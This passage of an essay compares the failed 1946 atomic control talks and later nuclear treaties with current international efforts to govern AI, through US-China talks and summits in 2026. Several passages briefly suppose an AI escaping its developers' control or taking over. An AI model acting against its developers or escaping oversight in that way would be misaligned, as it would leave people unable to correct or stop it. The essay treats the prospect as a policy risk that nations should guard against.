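The talks of 1946 had nearly every condition that makes the trade-off severe. Both plans aimed to eliminate atomic bombs, so inspectors would have had to find almost every hidden one. There were no satellites, and some American officials were so sure of their country's lead that they opposed a system to detect Soviet tests. An agreement without inspectors, which is close to what Gromyko first proposed, could not have reassured Washington.

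An inspector in the Soviet Union would have had trouble learning about the bomb without also learning other secrets, because Beria ran both the bomb project and the secret police, much as one office in Iraq both hid the weapons and guarded the dictator. Like the British, the Soviets also had a shortage to hide, in their case of uranium. The Americans had a shortage to hide too. Zaidi and Dafoe count among the risks for the United States that Moscow might discover how few bombs it had, or learn about its secret effort to buy up the world's best ore. Klaus Fuchs had already given Moscow a good idea of the number of bombs, but Washington did not know that.

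By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan got several things right. It concentrated on large, slow plants, did not require inspectors to guess at motives, and gave the work to an international staff. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor as one way around the trade-off, since it can tell each side whether the other is complying without revealing anything else.

A neutral monitor helps only if both sides believe it is neutral. Soviet officials expected the United States to control the Atomic Development Authority in practice, and the CIA's later use of inspectors in Iraq suggests that this worry was reasonable.

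A less ambitious agreement might have needed less inspection. In principle, the two governments could have agreed to keep a small number of bombs each, so that one or two hidden ones would not have mattered much. Neither plan proposed this, and it would have required the United States to help the Soviet Union build atomic bombs, or at least to wait while it did so.

All this assumes that both governments wanted an agreement if they could find a safe one. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) considers why adversaries negotiate at all before turning to how they can prove compliance without exposing themselves to espionage. Stalin probably wanted a bomb in any case, and if so, inspectors who posed no risk of spying would not have persuaded him to agree.

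### Ideology, politics, personalities and muddle

The model does not explain where the scores come from, but some of them come from ideology. Jervis argues that the worst result of being cheated is losing one's independence, and that this loss is worse if the winner has very different values. Ideology can explain why Americans worried so much more about a Soviet bomb than about a British one, although the weapon would have been the same.

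It is less clear that communism made the Soviet Union reject inspection on principle. Coe and Vaynman note that Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no military secrets at stake, and proposed inspecting missile factories in the 1960s. But according to a 1963 American study, Soviet leaders' second objection, after the fear of giving away targets, was to any authority on Soviet soil that they did not control. If that is right, this objection would have been stronger in 1946, when the proposed authority was to control the mines.

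States may also negotiate to get ahead. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims of arms control, along with disarmament and stability, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. The order of the stages in the 1946 plans fits this, since each plan began with a step the other side would see as a disadvantage. Coe and Vaynman counter that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by treaty. That is true, but its rival would have to agree to a treaty that left it weaker.

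The model treats each government as one person, so it leaves out domestic politics, which also affected the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the fight over the American atomic energy law, which ran at the same time as the talks, made international control a partisan issue. Truman's administration had also raised the public's hopes and needed Moscow to take the blame if the talks failed. This helps explain the hurried vote of December 1946, which was a poor way to win Soviet agreement but did show that Moscow had withheld it.

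Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels over arms control are mostly disagreements about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspection were harmless, a government could satisfy its own hawks by asking for more of it. This fits the senators who worried about hidden plants, but it does not explain why mining companies lobbied against international ownership.

Personalities account for some events that a table of scores would not predict. Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement in person, which may be why Bohr left their meeting so encouraged a few weeks before Hyde Park. Truman disliked Oppenheimer from their first meeting, later called him a "cry-baby scientist", and kept him away from policy after that, although Oppenheimer understood the American plan better than almost anyone. Stalin's character mattered most. He thought a great war was decades away, so an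 arms race looked much less bad to him than to the scientists.

Confusion also made agreement harder. When Stimson presented his ideas on control in September 1945, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. Vannevar Bush wrote that November that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". In December Byrnes left the passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, and had to restore them after Truman objected. The Soviet side was also hard to read. Molotov sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October 1946, but then stunned the Americans with a speech that attacked the Baruch Plan and called Baruch conceited. This confusion explains much of why the two governments spent months on the veto, which mattered little, but it explains much less about their disagreement over inspectors, because each side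 understood quite well what it stood to lose there.

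## The limited nuclear agreements that came later

If the 1946 talks failed because the United States feared hidden bombs and the Soviet Union feared inspectors, agreement should have become easier once a few hidden bombs mattered less, or once each country could watch the other from outside its borders. The agreements both countries joined between 1957 and 1972 mostly fit this prediction. They are an imperfect test because several conditions changed at once and none required either country to give up its bombs.

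### The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with fissile material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electric power. The Soviet government replied that this "Atoms for Peace" plan left the bombs untouched. In May 1954 Molotov told the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that reactors making electricity would also produce material for bombs, as Lilienthal's consultants had warned in 1946. The Soviet Union joined the talks anyway, because it hoped for scientific contacts and political influence and did not want the Americans to dominate civil atomic energy worldwide.

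The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and some people now want a similar agency for AI. The IAEA's name resembles that of the Atomic Development Authority, but the IAEA does not own the world's mines, enrichment plants or reactors. A country that received material or equipment through the IAEA promised not to use it for any military purpose, and inspectors could check the accounts and visit the plants concerned. The consultants had rejected almost exactly this arrangement, in which countries own the plants and foreigners inspect them.

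The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little. Each decided how much material to supply, and neither had to expose its own plants to inspectors. Soviet delegates even supported India and other developing countries that opposed strict safeguards. Both powers now had bombs and had stopped expecting the other to do without them. Congress had also loosened the 1946 law that kept American companies and officials from sharing atomic technology abroad.

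### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. People blamed the fallout for the death of one fisherman, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to all testing, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Fallout, unlike atomic war, was already doing harm, and it also fell on the testing countries' own citizens.

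A test ban also looked verifiable. The reference publisher EBSCO credits a nuclear scientist, the liaison between Eisenhower's staff and the scientific community, with convincing the administration that it could detect violations. An explosion in the air leaves debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, which is how the Americans discovered the Soviet test of 1949. An underground explosion leaves little to collect, so other countries have to rely on seismographs, which record tremors. A small explosion can look much like a small earthquake. Experts working on this problem designed a network of more than 150 posts on land and ten on ships, with special aircraft flights. According to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, another encyclopedia entry, they still expected that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

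Moscow regarded these inspections as espionage, and the dispute over them held up a treaty for years. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Two months later Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. Washington, which had once wanted about twenty, would not go below seven.

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that senior envoys would go to Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes Khrushchev's reply of 2 July as surprising. He withdrew his offer of inspections, but also stopped insisting that a treaty cover every kind of test. American, British and Soviet negotiators met on 15 July, and their governments signed a treaty on 5 August.

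The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders, as the U.S. Department of State explains. Each country checks the others with its own instruments. The negotiators had failed to agree on inspections, so they left out underground tests, the only ones that seemed to require inspectors.

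The Cuban missile crisis came closest to the shock that the atomic scientists had expected to make leaders cooperate. It probably did make Kennedy and Khrushchev want a test ban treaty. But the inspections Khrushchev offered after the crisis were too few for Washington, and he withdrew the offer within seven months. Fear helped produce an agreement, but only on the kinds of nuclear tests that required the least trust to ban.

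Neither side gave up much under the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb, and American leaders did not want a new nuclear power, even a friendly one, to start a war that Americans would have to fight. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

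Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and in return they may receive help with peaceful atomic energy. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons and promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors audit it, much as the Franck Report had proposed accounting for each pound of uranium. When some countries complained that inspections would burden only those without bombs, President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to inspectors too, but not military ones.

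The United States and the Soviet Union could agree because they were limiting other countries' weapons. Inspectors in West Germany or Japan would learn nothing about where Soviet missiles were. The countries that did give something up often had an ally's bombs to protect them, or no dangerous rival.

Auditing declared material has the weakness that the consultants described in 1946. Iraq belonged to the NPT and passed its inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on enrichment, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules, which let inspectors look more widely in countries that accept the rules.

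Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to tell how much the treaty restrained other countries, since bombs are expensive and many governments preferred to rely on an alliance.

### Secure second strikes and the agreements of 1972

When Bernard Brodie described the idea of a secure second strike in 1946, no country could have retaliated after a nuclear attack. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines, and neither could expect to destroy all of the other's missiles at once.

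A secure second strike made cheating much less dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 600 of the victim's, leaving 400. If the attacker had secretly built another 100, and each destroyed one more, the victim would still have 300, enough to ruin any country on earth. But if both countries had promised to have none, one that secretly kept ten could use them without facing nuclear retaliation. A government with a secure second strike therefore loses less if its rival cheats, and the rival gains less by cheating, so both need less trust to sign an agreement. Because this safety depends on keeping a large arsenal, it helps countries agree to limit their weapons but not to abolish them.

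The United States and the Soviet Union were also closer to equal in nuclear strength by then. In 1962 the Americans had been far ahead, and a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. Ten years later the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles, though the Americans led in other ways, so each country could accept a freeze without conceding that the other was stronger.

The rivals could now also count each other's missiles with spy satellites, which they had first flown successfully in the early 1960s. Diplomats used the term "national technical means of verification" for satellites, radars, seismographs and other equipment that a country uses to watch a rival from outside the rival's territory. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account reprinted by atomicarchive.com, mentions intensive research into checking agreements without access to the other side's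 territory.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One, the Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped launchers on submarines. Both countries could still replace old missiles with better ones.

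The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences to two sites in each country, and later to one. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might think it could attack first and survive the retaliation. A working nationwide defence might therefore have restored the advantage of striking first, and the treaty banned it before either country had one. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of State.

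Both agreements relied on national technical means, such as each side's own satellites, for verification. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and set up a joint commission to discuss complaints. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and then tore the radar down. A radar of that size takes years to build, so the Americans had plenty of warning.

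Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries spent the 1970s fitting several to each missile. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that the talks did more to stabilise the military balance than to reduce it, which seems about right. In August 1972 the congressman who introduced Wu's study of the Baruch Plan was more hopeful, and wrote that the end of the "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight.

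| Agreement | What countries gave up | How others checked | What the two rivals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Military use of what they received through the agency | Agency inspectors in receiving countries | All their bombs and plants |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | National instruments | All their bombs, and underground tests |
| NPT, 1968 | The right to acquire a bomb, for countries without one | Agency inspectors at declared civil plants | All their bombs |
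| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | More missile launchers, and nationwide missile defences | Satellites and other national technical means | All their bombs, and freedom to improve them |

### Pugwash

Some of the scientists from the 1940s campaign had a small part in this. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before he died, calling on governments to renounce war. The manifesto led to a meeting of 22 scientists from ten countries in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch attended, as did Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who had advised the Soviet delegation in the 1946 talks. The main organiser was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb.

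The manifesto was as ambitious as anything from 1946, but the later Pugwash conferences were private and mostly about narrower, technical questions. Participants spoke for themselves, though many of the Americans knew officials well, and the Soviet members needed their government's approval to travel.

The best evidence of the scientists' influence concerns test detection. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors in a country without foreign staff living there. Khrushchev offered to accept three in his letter to Kennedy that December. The idea had clearly reached him, but the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so it did not require the stations.

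Pugwash may have mattered more for the ABM Treaty. From 1964 American participants argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, a view that many Soviet colleagues at first found strange. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems to Johnson in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. The conferences may have helped change minds in Moscow. But in those five years Congress approved an American defence system, and the Soviet Union had trouble making its own work. Either could have persuaded Soviet leaders to sign without the scientists. Pugwash probably supplied arguments and made them familiar, and governments used them when they had other reasons to reach an agreement.

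### Right too early, or asking for less

These agreements may show that the scientists of 1945 were right but early. They had said that there was no defence against the bomb and that rivals would have to negotiate, and by 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that more or less accepted this. By then, better instruments had solved part of the verification problem, and leaders had faced, in the Cuban missile crisis, a danger that the scientists could only describe.

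On the other reading, the two countries agreed only once an agreement required much less of them. The American plan of 1946 would have opened the Soviet Union to foreign inspectors and eventually taken away America's bombs. The treaty of 1963 only required both countries to confine their nuclear tests to underground sites.

The second reading explains the years up to 1972 better. None of those agreements removed a bomb or put foreign inspectors at a Soviet or American weapons site. It is also hard to say the scientists were early, because the 1972 treaties depended on large arsenals that could survive an attack, and those arsenals came from the arms race the scientists had wanted to prevent. Waiting longer would not have made their original plan easier to accept.

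Later events give the first reading more support. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, although Soviet diplomats had refused permanent inspectors in 1947. Inspection technology had improved, but the larger change was that Gorbachev was much less determined to keep foreigners out. Bohr had hoped for this kind of openness, though he expected it to come before the arms race. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

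A ban on all nuclear tests is perhaps the fairest comparison, because what it required of countries stayed the same while detection improved. Countries agreed on a comprehensive treaty in 1996, with a worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Better detection made the ban easier to check but did not persuade enough governments to be bound by it.

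### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Most of the agreements between Washington and Moscow have since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. The last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Russia stopped cooperating with its inspections in 2023, according to Kiprinform's *Trump rejects Putin offer to extend New START limits after treaty expires*.

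New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia then promised to respect the limits only as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. China refused to join and said that the United States and Russia, which have far more weapons, should cut theirs first.

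These demands are harder to meet than those of 1972. There is no obvious level at which to freeze three unequal arsenals, and satellites cannot easily count short-range warheads in storage. But the United States and Russia still met all the conditions for a simple extension of New START, with roughly equal forces, secure second-strike capabilities and satellites, and they let the limits lapse anyway. Such conditions make an agreement possible, but they do not ensure that governments will want one.

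The wider system is under strain too. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the NPT ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States demanded a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Those attacks may make other governments wonder whether admitting inspectors will protect them, although the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement also worried many states at the conference.

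In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks to replace New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball calls this useful but "woefully insufficient" (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). He points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations on limits are under way.

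In one faint sign of movement, Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. But that morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his, which he called "a hard thing to do for me."

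## The claim that AI risk will bring nations together

On the day they issued their Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war, Trump and Xi also discussed artificial intelligence. Many AI researchers fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. This could happen in any country that builds powerful AI, and it might harm every other country too. Some researchers therefore expect the danger to make rival governments cooperate, just as the atomic scientists once expected the bomb to do.

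### Geoffrey Hinton's prediction

The best-known version of this claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In June 2024 he was asked whether AI companies could be made to spend about a third of their computing power on safety testing. He thought they might not object if the rule applied to all of them. Governments would have to impose it, though many governments were already competing for the lead in AI. Hinton said that no country wanted a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to take over, and that this "will force them to coordinate" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

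Hinton's forecast of cooperation applies only to preventing an AI takeover. He does not expect countries to cooperate on autonomous weapons, because the main arms exporters are building them.

The argument is stronger than the one the atomic scientists made, because a government that built the bomb alone gained a great deal, while a government that builds an AI it cannot control gains nothing. Suppose that in the model with two states, whoever builds the most powerful AI loses control of it and both states then score −5 (again an invented number). A state that builds gets −5 whatever its rival does. A state that refrains still gets 4 if its rival also refrains, and −5 if it does not, so refraining is never worse than building. In the first version of the bomb game, a state had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would refrain before it did so itself, but here it can refrain without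 any such confidence.

Deterrence, Bernard Brodie's alternative to international control, would not work here either, because no country could deter an AI that had escaped its developers' control.

Secrecy might also be less of an obstacle with AI than it was with the bomb. Telling Moscow how to build a better bomb would have made the Soviet Union more dangerous, whereas a country that found a way to keep AI under control would be safer if its rivals used it too. Hinton told GZERO Media (2025) that developers might build AI with something like "maternal instincts", so that it cared about people. Anyone who learned how to do that would have good reason to tell everyone. But a method for making AI do what its developers want may also make it more useful to an army, so a government might still hesitate to share it.

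All this assumes that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, doubts that it makes sense to talk of controlling a superintelligence. But he told the Clearer Thinking podcast that anyone who could do it would be "enormously powerful". The scores above are therefore wrong for a government that expects to keep control, because it will see AI as a prize, as American officials saw the nuclear monopoly.

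### Those who predict and those who only ask

Hinton has not always been so confident. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said that everyone was "in the same boat" and so "ought to be able to cooperate". He was giving a reason to cooperate rather than predicting that nations would. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, he said on another occasion that cooperation should be relatively easy for "rational" nations but might be difficult for the United States under "its current administration".

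That exception greatly narrows the forecast, because the United States has most of the leading AI companies. It also makes the forecast hard to test. If talks fail, its defenders can always say that one of the governments was not rational, much as Bohr could blame the failure of 1946 on a lack of confidence.

Most other prominent people who want nations to cooperate on AI do not predict that they will. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and issued a statement on the dangers of AI. They recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avoid a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and wrote that humanity needed to coordinate again. The Cold War is a more encouraging precedent than 1946, though the scientists at Pugwash mostly helped with agreements that let both sides keep their bombs.

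Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories of a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could say how much this would speed up progress. The request suggests that the signatories do not expect the companies to slow down together without governments. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, however, want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

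### The essay in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which claims that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that AI that rapidly improves itself in an intelligence explosion might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone.

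This is close to Hinton's premise, and to what Truman, Attlee and King said about the bomb in 1945. But much of Qing Yuan's essay explains why countries are not cooperating, and it does not conclude that they will. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries", evidently meaning the United States above all, for repeated export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations. The essay says these moves keep eroding trust between the major powers, which holds up work on military AI and on joint assessments of risk. It adds that a shared willingness to govern AI does not automatically produce common rules, because countries draw ethical red lines in different places.

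The proposed remedy is to begin with the least sensitive subjects. An extract on the journal's website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), suggests climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, so that countries can build trust through projects with visible results. Qing Yuan's order is more cautious and easier to start than Bohr's, which put the most dangerous subject first. But a government could cooperate on flood warnings for years without learning whether its rival was secretly training a dangerous model.

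The passage on human survival is a single sentence in a long essay, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Qing Yuan spends more time on inequality, citing World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of the world's large AI models and 91 percent of the venture capital. Still, the Party would hardly have printed the sentence in its theory journal if the idea were unwelcome in Beijing. Its publication is a real change from treating the idea as science fiction, but it does not show what Xi would give up. Molotov's offer of inspectors in 1946 was similarly vague.

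### Proposals modelled on 1946 and the IAEA

Proposals for an international AI institution often draw on the regulation of atomic energy. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. This body would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute (the specialised chips and computing time used to train and run AI models). It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used their models. The next month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would welcome an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

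The real IAEA does less than the comparison implies, since its inspectors stay out of the nuclear powers' weapons plants. The equivalent powers in AI are the United States and China, so an exact copy of the IAEA would inspect countries like Brazil and Japan but not the two most likely to build a superintelligence. The agency Altman and his colleagues described would need the right to inspect the leading American and Chinese companies, which is closer to what Lilienthal's consultants wanted in 1946.

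Later in 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can match people at most mental work.) Member countries would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI, but companies could still make AI for narrower purposes.

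This consortium resembles the Atomic Development Authority and has the same main advantage, which is that any project outside the authorised body is itself a violation. It also revives the 1946 disputes over the timing of each stage. The members would have to decide where to put the consortium's computers, and when American companies should stop their own work and hand over what they knew. An American government that thought its companies were ahead would want the handover to happen late, while a Chinese government would want it to happen early.

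### Whether AI is like the bomb

Some scholars think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that it is misdirecting American policy. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about how much power one person can hold. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company has a similar kind of personal power when deciding whether to release a model. But the president's order would kill people within the hour, whereas a released model does harm later, through users the company has never met. Gibbons cites two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing such a general and powerful technology to the public.

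People have also used the comparison to support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others cite the same history to argue for inspectors. The analogy cannot settle which policy is right, because the 1940s produced both a crash programme that built the bomb and a failed plan to control it.

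Gibbons's point about companies does affect whether governments could carry out an agreement. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments owned nearly everything a treaty would have covered, so they could have done what they signed. But private companies build most of the world's advanced AI and sell it to the public. A government that promised restraint would first have to impose it on domestic companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster. In September 2026 Trump instead had several top executives sign an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation.

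The history is still relevant despite the differences between the technologies. The 1946 talks failed largely because each government feared what the other might do during or after an agreement, and governments can have that fear about many technologies. How strong the fear should be for AI depends on what inspectors could check and what a country could gain by being first.

### What governments have agreed since 2023

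Governments accepted quite early that AI might be extremely dangerous. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If agreeing on the danger were enough to produce rules, the summits that followed should have produced some.

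The international AI summits gradually moved away from safety. The word was no longer in the title by February 2025, when Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, and the next summit, in New Delhi, was called the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the American Vice-President, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

| Date | Occasion | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
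| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | 28 countries and the EU declare that AI could do catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 16 companies promise to publish plans for managing severe risks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | They agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | About 60 countries, including China, sign a general statement; the United States and Britain decline |
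| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | A voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading AI's benefits |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | They agree to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The American side announces an understanding on military AI |
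| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown summit, Barbados | Guterres asks for a global framework within a year |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows that it is easier to agree without the main rivals. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Even the countries that signed set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

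The most important talks are those between the United States and China, which picked up in 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. He left American controls on chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Less than a week later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and hold a regular dialogue, though their governments described its subject differently. The White House said that both leaders would now use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

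On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. This would be more useful than a hotline because it might show whether both countries recognise the same dangers. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

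After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him using both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and most of what armies want AI for could fall under the first phrase but not the second. The official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but mentions no military agreement. If Beijing shares Bessent's understanding, the two countries have widened the promise that Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024. They have not said how either could check that the other is keeping it.

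In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. In 1945, the Interim Committee had likewise wanted to negotiate from a lead. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. A Chinese spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Each position suits the country that holds it. A worldwide body would give weight to the many developing countries that China courts, and it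 could slow down only countries that have advanced AI, of which the United States has the most.

Guterres's appeal in Barbados therefore faces an obstacle he cannot remove. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wants member states to write a framework with independent oversight, and that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that people had come to trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments had held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That is a fair description of civil nuclear power, but governments there mostly regulate companies on their own territory, which has little to do with getting rivals to limit a technology that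 each hopes will make it stronger.

Many of the countries in Barbados also wanted better access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister, said that participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing document called mainly for investment in AI in poorer countries, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Countries with little compute have good reason to ask for more of it before they discuss limits. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan appealed to a similar wish, and the IAEA, which grew out of it, helped spread atomic technology as well as inspect it.

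### Incidents as a spur to agreement

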